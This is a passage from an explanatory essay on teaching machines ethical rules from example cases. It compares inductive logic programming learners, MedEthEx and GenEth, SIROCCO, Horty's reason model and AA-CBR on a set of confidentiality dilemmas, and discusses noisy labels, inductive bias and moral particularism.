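unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_SupportEvidence(X).
unethical(X) :- answer(X), spreadFalseBelief(X).
```

In step 3, ILED could equally well have chosen "exploits emotions" for the second rule. It would then have had to add "spreads false belief" in step 4, and would have reached the printed final rules two steps early. Under this reading, those rules therefore fit all six cases, although the printed steps don't lead to them.

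Of the two versions, only the shorter rule makes it unethical to give an answer that spreads a false belief without playing on anyone's emotions. None of the six cases shows which version is right. Katzouris and colleagues acknowledge that ILED picks at random among new rules that are equally good for the current window, so chance may determine whether the learned rule protects a customer from such answers. The hand-written rule against incorrect information might still prohibit them.

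The trainer could also keep the default reading and record supporting evidence for the fourth and fifth answers. ILED would then learn only that unsupported answers are unethical, because the third and sixth answers lack evidence too. To teach it about emotions, the trainer would need an answer that is well supported but unethical because it frightens the customer.

### Identical cases with opposite labels

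Suppose an employee gives a client's address to her sister. One trainer labels this wrong and another labels an identical case permitted. The two cases have the same recorded conditions, so any rule that covers one also covers the other. ILED stops and returns no solution. Katzouris and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels contain no contradictions and that rules learned earlier stay valid. Their video data contained labelling errors, so they selected an error-free part by hand for their tests.

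The assumption that rules stay valid is awkward for ethics because norms can change, and then the same facts get a different label. For example, disclosure in the plutonium case went from forbidden to permitted when the American Bar Association dropped its imminence requirement. If ILED were given that case once from before the change and once from after it, it would find no solution unless someone had recorded the date as a feature. In the customer service paper, Dyoub and colleagues claim that their approach copes with changes of ethics over time because it combines non-monotonic logic with incremental learning. But non-monotonic logic lets a program revise its conclusion when it gets new facts about a case, and a change of norm leaves those facts the same.

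Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, point out that ILED cannot remove anything. A program that removes rules must also accept that some cases won't fit, since dropping the rule about the sister would leave the first trainer's case unexplained. Their program does both. When two cases have identical conditions but lead to conflicting rules, it compares the rules' scores based on the cases seen so far and drops the lower-scoring rule. It looks for conflicts within each new window, and between that window and all earlier cases.

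They tested this on 1,000 examples from CAVIAR, the video dataset that Katzouris and colleagues used, after replacing a small share of the labels with wrong ones. F1 combines precision with the share of real events that the program finds, and a perfect score is 1:

| Inconsistent labels | F1 on training data | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.984 | 0.933 |
| 0.2% | 0.896 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 0.836 | 0.664 |

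These percentages are roughly one, two and ten wrong labels. The 20-point drop from the second wrong label is odd, but the test data had only about 100 examples, so a few rare events may explain part of it. The program still did much better than the two simpler fixes of skipping any window that causes a conflict and stopping learning after a set number of conflicts. But trainers at a customer service desk would probably disagree about more than 1% of cases, and the results give little reason to expect good rules there.

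In the ethical test's single example, a teenager tells a chatbot, "I am so sad, I want to die", and people suggest replies, some of which encourage self-harm and some of which discourage it. The program kept the higher-scoring rule, and Wang, Li and Bao then checked that it agreed with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm. The program doesn't use those laws to choose between rules. Wang, Li and Bao expect most people to agree with the rules it learns. If most of the suggestions had been malicious, the program would presumably have kept the rule that encourages self-harm.

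### Treating a case as an error or an exception

Most disputed cases are not identical. If the odd case differs from the others in some recorded feature, a learner can usually fit it by adding an exception. But if the label was a slip, the exception will be a mistake too. ILASP, the system that De Angelis and colleagues used for comparison, decides this by weighing the length of the rules against the cases they get wrong. According to *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020), each case can carry a penalty, and the program looks for the rules H with the lowest score:

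score(H) = length of H + sum of the penalties of the cases that H gets wrong

*A Model-Oriented Approach for Lifting Symmetries in Answer Set Programming* (2022) explains that the length is, by default, the number of literals, so each conclusion and each condition adds 1.

Five of the seven cases from the previous section show how this works: cases 1 to 4, which are wrong, and case 6, which is permitted. Cases 4 and 6 both involve a client's threat, but only in case 6 can the recipient, the police, do anything about it. Each case has a penalty of 3. The simplest rule has a length of 2:

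```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X).
```

It gets only case 6 wrong. Adding the right exception brings the length to 6:

```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- danger(X), not cannot_help(X).
```

Assume that the program may write exceptions only through `ab`. The scores then depend on how many cases like case 6 the teacher has supplied:

| Rules | Length | Score with one such case | Score with two |
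|---|---|---|---|
| without the exception | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| with the exception | 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

An exception for every kind of danger would be one condition shorter, but it would get case 4 wrong and score 8 in both columns.

With one case like case 6, ILASP keeps the simple rule and treats the label as an error. The learned rule then makes it wrong to tell the police about a client who has threatened to hurt someone. With two such cases, ILASP learns the exception, even if the second is a copy of the first, because *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) counts the penalty again each time the same case occurs. A teacher can also get the exception from a single case by setting the penalty at 5 instead of 3, since ignoring the case would then add more to the score ILASP minimises than the exception would.

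This works well when the errors are random. Law and colleagues had ILASP learn a concept from graph theory, and with enough examples it was well over 90% accurate even when 20% of the labels were wrong. In a test on travel preferences, it was still almost 80% accurate with 40% of them wrong. Random errors follow no common pattern, so a rule that fits some of them will usually get other cases wrong.

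### Rare judgements and common prejudices

Ethical exceptions are often rare. A customer service desk may handle thousands of requests for client information before a client threatens to kill someone, which is the case where the exception matters most. Law and colleagues had the same problem with the video data, where only 22 of 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments showed a change in who was meeting whom. They gave these 22 pairs a penalty of 100, because with a penalty of 1, ILASP would probably have treated them all as errors and learned no rules.

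Prejudices, by contrast, are easier to learn because they produce similar labels again and again. Some trainers may assume that a husband is entitled to know about his wife's medication, and so label it permitted when an employee tells him without her consent. "The recipient is the client's husband" is a short exception, with a total cost of 3 in the notation above, so two such labels are enough for ILASP to learn it. A hundred would make the exception look very well supported, though they would only show that the trainers share the assumption.

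A reader of the learned rules could notice the exception for husbands and object to it. A discarded judgement is harder to notice, because the simple rule about client information looks the same whether the program ignored case 6 or was never given it. A program that penalises missed cases already has to identify them, so it could print them next to the rules with almost no extra work. Someone could then review the rare cases by hand.

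The program could also ask the teacher about a conflict before it drops anything. This is probably the best remedy when the conflict comes from a missing feature. The trainers who disagreed about the sister may have imagined different situations, and one of them may answer that the sister was already looking after the client. Adding that feature then removes the contradiction. But asking takes an expert's time, and the expert may defend a prejudice. People aren't always consistent either. When Law and colleagues used data from 60 people who had compared ten cars in pairs, some had given answers that no ranking could fit. Asking also delays the decision. In their 2020 review, Dyoub and colleagues describe a proposal by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello that robots should suspend operation and ask for human guidance when their reasoning fails. Such a delay is safe when an employee is deciding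 whether to give out an address, but not when the employee is deciding whether to report a threat to kill.

A company could also give important cases a higher penalty, as Law and colleagues did for the 22 moments. It could give every case with a threat to life a penalty of 100, or an infinite one, which forces the program to fit the case. But the person who sets the penalties has to know which rare labels to trust, and a mistaken label on a heavily weighted case will force a bad exception into the rules. If two contradictory cases both have infinite penalties, there is no solution, as with ILED. Wang, Li and Bao also object that when cases keep arriving, nobody knows in advance which ones will be inconsistent.

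Some cases disagree because they come from places with different rules. North Dakota requires a lawyer to reveal what is needed to prevent a death, while the American Bar Association's rule only permits it. A program that pooled cases of lawyers who stayed silent would treat this difference between rules as a contradiction. For this reason, Wang, Li and Bao suggest separate rule bases for people in different regions. Somebody then has to decide which community a case belongs to, which is hard when a client in one state calls an employee in another. Local majorities can still outvote local minorities, and a separate rule base may protect a local prejudice from outside correction.

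Splitting the cases also makes a program more likely to miss rare exceptions. Suppose two regions agree that an employee may tell the police about a threat, and each has supplied one case like case 6. With the penalties above, ILASP learns the exception from the pooled cases. If each region trains its own program, each program discards its single case as an error.

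## How can past cases settle conflicts between duties?

When a client threatens to hurt someone, an employee's duty to keep the client's confidence conflicts with a duty to protect that person. The learners described so far represent this conflict as a rule with an exception for danger. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross instead lists seven prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier duty in the situation overrides it. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, summarise them as duties to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid causing harm and develop one's own abilities.

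Ross offered no procedure for ranking these duties when they conflict, so people have to judge each situation for themselves. Anderson and colleagues object that someone could then justify almost anything by claiming that the duty supporting it matters most. They keep Ross's several duties but add a decision procedure, which a program learns from cases where ethicists agree on the answer. Ethicists then try the learned principle on further cases, and the program revises it if the ethicists disagree with its results. The philosopher John Rawls recommended moving back and forth between cases and principles in this way.

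### A patient who refuses treatment

The program MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist rates how well each action satisfies each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the greatest satisfaction).

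In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. Accepting the refusal scores −2 for avoiding harm, −2 for doing good and +2 for autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The ethicist judges that the doctor should accept, so the program subtracts the second set of values from the first and gets −4, −4 and +3. It does the same for three more cases:

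| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Relief for some symptoms of a virus, untrue rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months, false belief that he is free of cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Safe surgery on a large facial growth, depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

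MedEthEx also receives each case in reverse as a negative example. ILP then looks for conditions that cover the four cases and none of the reversed ones. It found that one action is preferable to another if the differences between them satisfy at least one of these lines:

```
autonomy >= 3
avoid_harm >= -1, do_good >= -3, autonomy >= -1
avoid_harm >= 1, autonomy >= -2
do_good >= 3, autonomy >= -2
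```

Under this rule, the doctor should try again to persuade the patient if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either lead to preventable harm or deprive the patient of a significant benefit. Otherwise, the doctor should accept the refusal.

With three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has only 18 possible cases, and the principle settles all of them. The first line alone, based on the antibiotic case, settles the nine in which the refusal is fully autonomous. Many doctors would agree with that line. Four example cases were enough to learn the principle only because the researchers had already reduced the dilemma to 18 possibilities.

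It would be simpler to give each duty a fixed weight and choose the action with the highest total. In their 2020 review, Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as working this way, but Anderson and colleagues reject fixed weights as not expressive enough. Their own cases show why. If h, g and a are the weights of avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy, then:

- case 1 requires −4h − 4g + 3a > 0, so h + g must be less than 0.75a;
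- case 3 requires 2h + 2g − 2a > 0, so h + g must be greater than a.

No positive weights satisfy both conditions. The learned principle can fit both cases because it makes full autonomy decisive, however much is at stake, but allows harm to outweigh partial autonomy.

### Learning the duties as well

The researchers chose MedEthEx's duties beforehand, but its successor, GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts with none. An ethicist enters a case, lists the features that matter and picks the better action. GenEth then infers a duty to maximise any feature present in the better action and to minimise any present in the worse one.

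One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. There are six cases, including a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital and another who is not braking for a person in the road. From these, GenEth learned that one action is preferable to another if at least one of the following is true:

- it does better at staying in the lane;
- it does better at preventing a collision;
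- it does better at preventing imminent harm to people;
- it does better at keeping to the speed limit, and is at most one point worse at preventing harm;
- it is at most one point worse at staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

The fourth condition allows the car to stop an ordinary speeder but not the one on the way to hospital, which is sensible.

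The first and third conditions can conflict. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to miss a pedestrian. Keeping the car in its lane is preferable under the first condition, and letting her swerve is preferable under the third. GenEth treats two actions as equally good if each is preferable to the other, so the principle allows the car to take over, stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything a driving system would have to do and that more cases would refine the principle. One more case would probably fix this problem if someone thought to include it.

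According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), GenEth later controlled simulated Nao robots, which chose among six actions, such as charging themselves or reminding a patient to take medication. GenEth can justify a choice by showing how two options compare on each feature and which part of the principle applies.

### Are the values arbitrary?

The values from −2 to 2 may seem arbitrary, and in the MedEthEx cases a lot can depend on one point. In case 2, the ethicist judged that relief from some symptoms would improve the patient's life somewhat, and scored it +1. If the ethicist had scored relief +2 and refusing it −2, the differences in favour of accepting the patient's refusal would have been 0, −4 and +2, which are the differences in case 4 with the signs reversed. The two cases would have had the same values but opposite verdicts, so no principle could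 have fitted both.

Anderson and colleagues reply that each value has a stated meaning in their dilemma. For example, −2 for doing good means that the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life significantly. A doctor can usually tell a significant improvement from a slight one, even if the number alone means little.

GenEth also allows the scale to change. If two cases have the same values but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist must either add a feature that distinguishes them or widen the range of values. In the driving example, values for preventing harm initially ran from −1 to 1. The fourth case, in which the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, required a range from −2 to 2.

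These replies answer much of the objection. But both programs subtract values, so they treat a change from −2 to 0 as equal to a change from −1 to 1, and the values' stated meanings don't guarantee that the two changes are equal. An ethicist who has already decided the verdict might also adjust the values until they fit it.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* raises the more basic objection that a properly programmed machine may eventually have only one duty, to produce enough expected welfare. It argues that the Andersons simply assume that such a principle needs exceptions. A machine with only one duty would face no conflict between duties, but a hospital would still have to decide how much welfare is enough, and whether a patient's refusal matters apart from its effects on welfare.

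### GenEth and five ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by giving ethicists the same dilemmas and counting how often they agreed with its answers, a method they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with GenEth's, and a majority agreed with it on every question. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) still includes the test in a short review of formal evaluations of ethical machines.

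This evidence is weaker than it sounds. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with every answer. Without them, the figure is 95 out of 112, or about 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from GenEth's training cases. Agreement on those shows that other ethicists share the trainer's judgement, but not that the principle works on new cases. Only about 11 questions were new, and some of these were close to the training cases. One of the two new driving questions repeated the case of the driver who brakes for the hay, but without the vehicle behind.

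The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the subject of MedEthEx. Anderson and Anderson think machines are less likely to make decisions in such a sensitive area, and should not make them at all where ethicists genuinely disagree. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they add that it is unfair to reject machine ethics because of a few extreme dilemmas, since most of a care robot's decisions are not about life and death. That seems right for medication reminders, but in confidentiality the hard cases are the main reason to want a decision procedure.

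### Finding the relevant precedents

Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO helps people find the parts of the engineers' code and the past opinions of the NSPE's Board of Ethical Review that bear on a new case, but it does not produce a principle or a verdict. In its opinions, the board explains which clauses apply to which facts and which earlier cases are similar. McLaren proposed in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (2003) that these links show what an abstract clause means in practice.

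The user describes the new case as a series of events in a restricted vocabulary. SIROCCO looks for stored cases with similar events in a similar order, then suggests the clauses and precedents that the board connected with those events. If an engineer found a dangerous process at a client's factory, SIROCCO might retrieve the clause on confidentiality, the clause on notifying the authorities and a case in which the board had to choose between them. Anderson and Anderson note that SIROCCO makes no judgements, so the engineer would still have to decide which clause to follow.

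McLaren evaluated SIROCCO on cases the board had already analysed, comparing its suggestions with the clauses and precedents the board had cited. SIROCCO matched them better than an ordinary text-search program or a version of SIROCCO without the board's links between clauses and facts. This result supports McLaren's idea about the links, at least for retrieval. It doesn't show whether engineers who use SIROCCO make better decisions.

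### Decisions as priorities between reasons

It has proved hard to explain exactly how a precedent binds a later decision. The philosopher John Horty, who wrote a book on the logic of precedent (Horty, 2025), has developed a formal account called the reason model. It represents a case by its *factors*, which are features that count for one side. In the seven confidentiality cases, "client information" and "recipient cannot help" count towards "wrong", while "consent", "danger" and "public information" count towards "permitted".

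Whoever decides a case gives an outcome and a reason, which consists of one or more factors on the winning side. The decision then gives that reason priority over all the losing factors together. More exactly, suppose the winning reason is R and the losing factors are L. For any set of factors U on the losing side and V on the winning side, the decision ranks

U < V whenever U ⊆ L and R ⊆ V.

The ranking also holds if someone removes a factor from the losing side or adds one to the winning side. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors both above and below another. Later decision-makers may decide as they like, as long as their decisions are consistent with the earlier ones. *A factor based definition of precedential constraint* describes this as a requirement to respect earlier courts' assessment of the balance of reasons.

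Three of the seven cases involve a conflict between factors:

- In case 5, consent is the only factor for "permitted", so it outranks client information and "cannot help" together.
- In case 6, danger outranks client information.
- In case 4, danger loses. The reason can't be client information alone, because case 6 ranks that below danger, so it must include "cannot help".

The label of case 4 does not show whether the reason was "cannot help" alone or together with client information. Suppose an employee tells a friend about threats made by the employee's neighbour. The friend cannot help, but the threats are not client information. If the reason in case 4 was "cannot help" alone, this disclosure must also be wrong, which seems harsh. If the reason included client information, case 4 does not apply. An alternative, the result model, does not use reasons. A precedent binds only if the new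 case has all the winning factors of the old one and no additional losing factors, so case 4 would not apply to the neighbour either.

In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015), Horty argues that courts are better understood as producing a shared ranking of reasons than as writing and modifying rules. Many judges build this ranking piece by piece, as each decides the case in front of them.

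Ilaria Canavotto and Horty propose to build norms for machines in the same way. *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023) outlines this work, which is joint with Eric Pacuit and could be applied to a robot childminder. *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning* (Canavotto, 2023) presents it as a hybrid approach to acquiring and representing norms. At a customer service desk, supervisors could decide difficult questions about disclosure as they arise and give a reason each time. The program would then work out which decisions those rulings leave open in later cases. Nobody would have to write a complete set of rules in advance, but an early mistake would bind everyone until someone with enough authority overruled it.

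Canavotto and Horty's *The Importance of Intermediate Factors* defends a version of the model with factors between the basic facts and the final issue. Trevor Bench-Capon had argued that such factors play no part in how precedents bind. At the service desk, "authorised" would be such a factor. If a supervisor decided that a carer with a signed letter counts as authorised, that decision could guide later cases even if their other facts were different. The Vienna research funder WWTF describes a related project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis, which aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions.

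### An eighth case

A client has threatened to hurt someone, but says he doesn't mind if his sister knows. An employee tells the sister, who lives abroad and can do nothing about it. None of the seven cases combines client information, consent, danger and a recipient who cannot help, and the defeasible logic rules that fitted those cases produced no verdict on this one.

Case 5 settles it under the reason model. That case has the same two factors for "wrong" and only consent for "permitted", yet the disclosure was permitted. The eighth case merely adds danger, which also counts towards "permitted". Formally, case 5 implies

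{client information, cannot help} < {consent, danger}.

A verdict of "wrong" would reverse this ranking, so the disclosure must be permitted. The result model gives the same answer for the same reason.

The eighth case also contains every factor of case 4, where the act was judged wrong. But case 4 has no consent, so it doesn't force the same verdict here. The employee still can't give danger alone as the reason, because client information and "cannot help" together outweighed danger in case 4. The reason also has to include consent.

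All of this assumes that danger never counts against disclosure, which the next section questions.

### Deciding the same case by argument

Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) does not need reasons or sides. As described in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025), each past case is an argument for its outcome, and there is also a default outcome with no features. A case attacks another case, or the default, if it has the opposite outcome and contains all of the other's features plus at least one more. There is no attack if a third case with the attacker's outcome falls between them, meaning that it contains all of the target's features plus at least one more, and its own features are some but not all of the attacker's. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks,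 because such past cases are irrelevant to it.

The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks. It rejects the arguments that these attack, accepts any argument whose attackers it has all rejected, and continues until nothing changes. If it has accepted the default, that is the outcome, and otherwise the outcome is the opposite. For the eighth case, with "permitted" as the default:

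1. The new case attacks case 7, which concerns public information.
2. Nothing attacks cases 4 and 5, so the program accepts both.
3. Case 4 ("wrong") attacks case 6 ("permitted"), so the program rejects case 6.
4. Case 5 ("permitted") attacks cases 1 to 3 ("wrong"), so the program rejects those.
5. Only cases 1 to 3 attacked the default, so the program accepts it.

The outcome is again "permitted". With "wrong" as the default, case 5 would attack it directly and the outcome would be the same.

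The two methods sometimes disagree. Suppose a client consents to a disclosure, there is no danger, and the teacher has not recorded that the recipient cannot help. The reason model follows case 5 and permits the disclosure, because the new case has one fewer factor against it. In AA-CBR, case 5 is irrelevant because it has a feature that the new case lacks. Cases 4, 6 and 7 are also irrelevant, so only cases 1 to 3 remain and the outcome is "wrong". With these seven cases, AA-CBR lets an employee share details with the client's consent only if the recipient could not help in an emergency.

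This happens because AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favours, as Fungwacharakorn and colleagues point out. The teacher could fix this by adding a case with consent alone or by leaving "cannot help" out of case 5, although the same omission misled FOLD.

### What the teacher supplies, and what happens without a precedent

| Method | Supplied for each past case | If no past case settles the matter |
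|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx and GenEth | values for each duty under both actions, and the better action | the principle may still favour one action, or both equally |
| SIROCCO | facts, with the board's links to clauses and other cases | a person decides, with whatever similar material it finds |
| Reason model | factors and their sides, outcome, reason | either decision is allowed and becomes a precedent |
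| AA-CBR | features and outcome, plus one default for all cases | it still gives an outcome |

AA-CBR requires the least information from the teacher, and one result is the mistake about consent. SIROCCO requires the most, but the engineers' board already writes most of it down. Horty's model requires a reason for each decision, which is more work than attaching a label, though a supervisor who has just decided a case can probably give one.

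In MedEthEx and GenEth, an ethicist does some of the reasoning when assigning the values. In the eighth case, telling the sister prevents no harm, so an ethicist might give "preventing harm" the same value as in case 5, where there was no danger. The two cases would then have identical values, and any learned principle would have to treat them alike. The answer is the same as before, but the ethicist has reasoned about the danger before the program starts.

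AA-CBR and the reason model give different results for the earlier example of the sealed file, in which the police want client information that would avert a serious danger but a court has sealed it. Under the reason model, case 6 doesn't settle whether to disclose it, because the seal is an additional factor against disclosure. AA-CBR permits disclosure because case 6 is the most specific relevant case and no past case mentions a seal, so the seal has no effect. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues give a similar example, in which a bank has rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and a new applicant has the same problem but also a good relationship with the bank. The outcome under AA-CBR is another rejection, whereas the reason model would leave the bank free to approve the application.

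The reason model's answer is more honest, but the employee must still decide what to tell the police. If a supervisor refuses their request and gives the seal as the reason, that decision provides the ranking that the rules in defeasible logic lacked, and later employees can rely on it. However, each factor is either present or absent, so the decision ranks the seal above any danger, whether the threat is a slap or a bomb. Horty has also developed a version of the model that records degrees. At first, adding degrees made the reason model equivalent to the result model, so the stated reasons no longer made a difference. *Modifying the reason model* proposes a change that keeps the two models distinct.

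## How much can a few cases settle?

FOLD's rules, Horty's reason model and AA-CBR all permit the disclosure in the eighth case, where the client consents to his sister being told about a threat she can do nothing to stop. The labels of the first seven cases don't force that answer, so each method also relies on some assumption about how rules or reasons work.

### Counting the rules that fit

The cases use four yes-or-no features: whether the information is about a client, whether the client consented, whether there is danger, and whether the recipient is unable to help. ("Public information" means that the first answer is no.) These features can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways. Cases 1 to 3 have the same combination, so the seven cases cover only five of the 16. Each of the other 11 could be wrong or permitted, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways of judging them that agree with every label.

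The eighth case is among those 11, and half of the 2,048 ways make it wrong. One of them is easy to write down:

```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X), not consent(X), not danger(X).
wrong(X) :- danger(X), cannot_help(X).
```

The first line covers cases 1 to 3 and the second covers case 4. Neither covers case 5, which has consent and no danger, or case 6, where the police can help, or case 7, which has none of the four features. So these rules fit the seven cases as well as FOLD's do, but under the second line it is wrong to tell the sister. Someone might reasonably think this, because news of a threat only frightens people who can't do anything about it.

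Adding features makes the problem much worse. If the teacher also records whether a court has sealed the file, and the answer is no in all seven cases, 27 of the 32 possible combinations are unseen. That leaves 2²⁷, or about 134 million, ways to judge them.

### When each factor always counts the same way

Horty's model assumes that client information and "cannot help" always count towards "wrong", and consent and danger towards "permitted". One can then argue *a fortiori*: if a disclosure was permitted, a disclosure with less against it or more in its favour must be permitted too, and the reverse holds for wrong ones. This assumption settles nearly everything:

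| Combinations | How many | Verdict | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| consent, whatever else is true | 8 | permitted | case 5 |
| no consent, danger, "cannot help" absent | 2 | permitted | case 6 |
| public information, no other feature | 1 | permitted | case 7 |
| client information, no consent, no danger | 2 | wrong | cases 1 to 3 |
| client information, no consent, danger, cannot help | 1 | wrong | case 4 |
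| public information, no consent, cannot help | 2 | open | |

One of the two open combinations involves no danger, such as telling the shop's opening hours to someone who couldn't help in an emergency. The other involves danger, such as passing on a public flood warning to someone who can do nothing about the flood. There would normally be four ways to judge these two cases. But under the assumption, danger can't turn "permitted" into "wrong", so if giving out the opening hours is permitted, passing on the flood warning must be too. That leaves three ways to judge them.

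The teacher could have avoided even this by choosing a different case 7, in which the person who asked for the opening hours couldn't help. The label "permitted" would then have settled all eight combinations with public information, and the five distinct cases would have determined all 16 verdicts.

Most of the narrowing comes from the assumption, which cuts 2,048 possibilities to three. The assumption also excludes the two-line program above, which permits disclosure in case 5 but not in the eighth case. Those cases differ only in that the eighth involves danger, so under that program danger would have to count against disclosure. Anyone who thinks it sometimes does will reject the assumption, which leaves the eighth case undecided again.

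### What the designer adds

The ILP systems in earlier sections don't assume that factors have a fixed direction. They narrow the choice with mode declarations and a preference for short rules, neither of which comes from the cases.

The preference for short rules doesn't settle the eighth case by itself. Suppose a learned rule may conclude only "wrong", and its conditions may be any of the four features or their default negations. Counting each conclusion and each condition as 1, as ILASP does, the two-line program has a length of 7. Nothing shorter fits the seven cases, but three other programs are equally short. One of them replaces the second line with this:

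```
wrong(X) :- cannot_help(X), not consent(X).
```

With this line, the disclosure to the sister is permitted. Two of the four shortest programs permit it and the other two prohibit it, so the verdict may depend on which program the learner finds first.

Now suppose the designer writes mode declarations under which "wrong" may depend only on client information and on `ab`, the predicate for exceptions. The shortest program that fits then has a length of 8:

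```
wrong(X) :- client_info(X), not ab(X).
ab(X) :- consent(X).
ab(X) :- danger(X), not cannot_help(X).
```

This is a shorter form of FOLD's result, and it permits the disclosure. The labels and the preference for short rules are the same as before. Only the declarations have changed, and they determine what the employee may tell the sister, even though the designer may have had no view on her case.

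Leaving out a feature has an even larger effect. If the designer leaves out consent, only eight combinations are possible. The cases still show five of them, which leaves eight ways of judging the other three. The drop from 2,048 is misleading, because the program now has to explain case 5 by the neighbour's inability to help. It has no other way to tell that case from cases 1 to 3. If the designer leaves out "cannot help" instead, cases 4 and 6 become identical but have opposite labels, so no rule fits. This second mistake is much better because the designer finds out about it.

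Machine learning researchers call assumptions of this kind *inductive bias*, and every learner needs them. A program with no inductive bias would have 2,048 candidate rules and no reason to choose one over another. But the number of rules a program could have learned matters when someone claims that it learned an ethical rule from a handful of cases.

### How many random cases would be enough

Learning theory gives a standard answer for a learner that chooses from a finite set of rules H. Let e be the error rate we are willing to tolerate on new cases and d the chance we are willing to take of exceeding it. A rule that gets more than a share e of cases wrong will fit one random case with a probability below 1 − e, and m independent ones with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). With |H| rules to choose from, the chance that any such bad rule fits all m cases is at most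 |H| × exp(−em). To keep this at or below d, it is enough that

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

Four yes-or-no features give 16 combinations, and each combination can have either verdict, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible rules. If we allow a 5% chance that the error rate exceeds 10%, the number of cases is (11.09 + 3.00) / 0.1, which rounds up to 141.

The bound of 141 cases is larger than the 16 possible cases because it assumes that cases arrive at random, and many of those will be repeats, like cases 1 to 3. A teacher who could choose the cases would just label all 16. If every factor has a known, fixed direction, only 168 of the 65,536 rules are possible. Then 82 random cases are enough, and the five well-chosen ones above fully determine the rule. With ten features and no such assumption, the bound rises to 7,128 random cases, while labelling every combination would take 1,024.

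The bound applies only when the training cases are independent draws from the same source as the future ones, every label is correct, and the set H contains a rule that fits all the training cases. Ethical training cases rarely meet these conditions, because researchers make up scenarios to illustrate a point, trainers disagree, and norms change. But the bound covers the worst case, so a learner may do well with fewer examples.

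The error rate also counts all requests equally, however serious they are. If one request in a thousand involves a threat to kill, a program could handle every such request wrongly and add only 0.1 percentage points to its error rate, far below the 10% limit. Lowering e to 0.1% would raise the number of cases needed to 14,087, and even that wouldn't guarantee that the program handles the threats correctly.

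### Dancy's argument against lists of exceptions

So far the right rule has been one of a known set, and the only difficulty was to find it. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, doubts that morality needs such rules. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he sets out an argument that one can apply to exceptions as follows:

1. A feature that counts in favour of a belief or an act in one case can count for nothing in another, or even count against it.
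2. Moral reasons work like other reasons in this respect.
3. Whenever a feature changes its effect, some other feature of the case explains the change, but there is no limit to the features that might do so.
4. So nobody who writes exceptions into a rule can be sure that the list is complete.

Dancy calls the first premise, extended to all reasons, *holism*. He supports it with the example of an object that looks red to someone. Normally this is a reason to believe that it is red. But if the person has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe that the object is blue. The appearance then no longer supports "red" at all, rather than supporting it weakly and being outweighed by a stronger reason.

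For the second premise, Dancy argues that it would be strange if moral thinking had a logic of its own, especially since nobody can say with confidence which reasons are the moral ones. For the third, he uses the example of making a promise. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force, and he sees "no obvious stopping point" to such additions. He thinks even a complete list of these conditions would not be a reason to keep the promise, because a condition such as having made the promise freely only allows the promise to be a reason.

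Dancy himself concludes that moral thought doesn't depend on a supply of principles, though he allows that a few reasons might never vary. He also thinks people can learn from past cases, which may show that a feature could matter in a new case but not that it must. A particularist could therefore use SIROCCO, which retrieves similar cases and leaves the decision to a person, but would object to the *a fortiori* step that settled 14 of the 16 combinations.

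The first premise holds up well for confidentiality. The fact that a file contains a client's information is a reason to keep it from other people, but it is also the reason to give it to the client when she asks for it. Danger is a reason to tell the police about a threat, but it is also the reason not to give a violent man his former wife's address when he rings to ask for it and she is hiding from him. Even consent can count against disclosure. In the eighth case, the client may be happy for his sister to know because he wants to frighten her, and the employee would then be delivering his threat.

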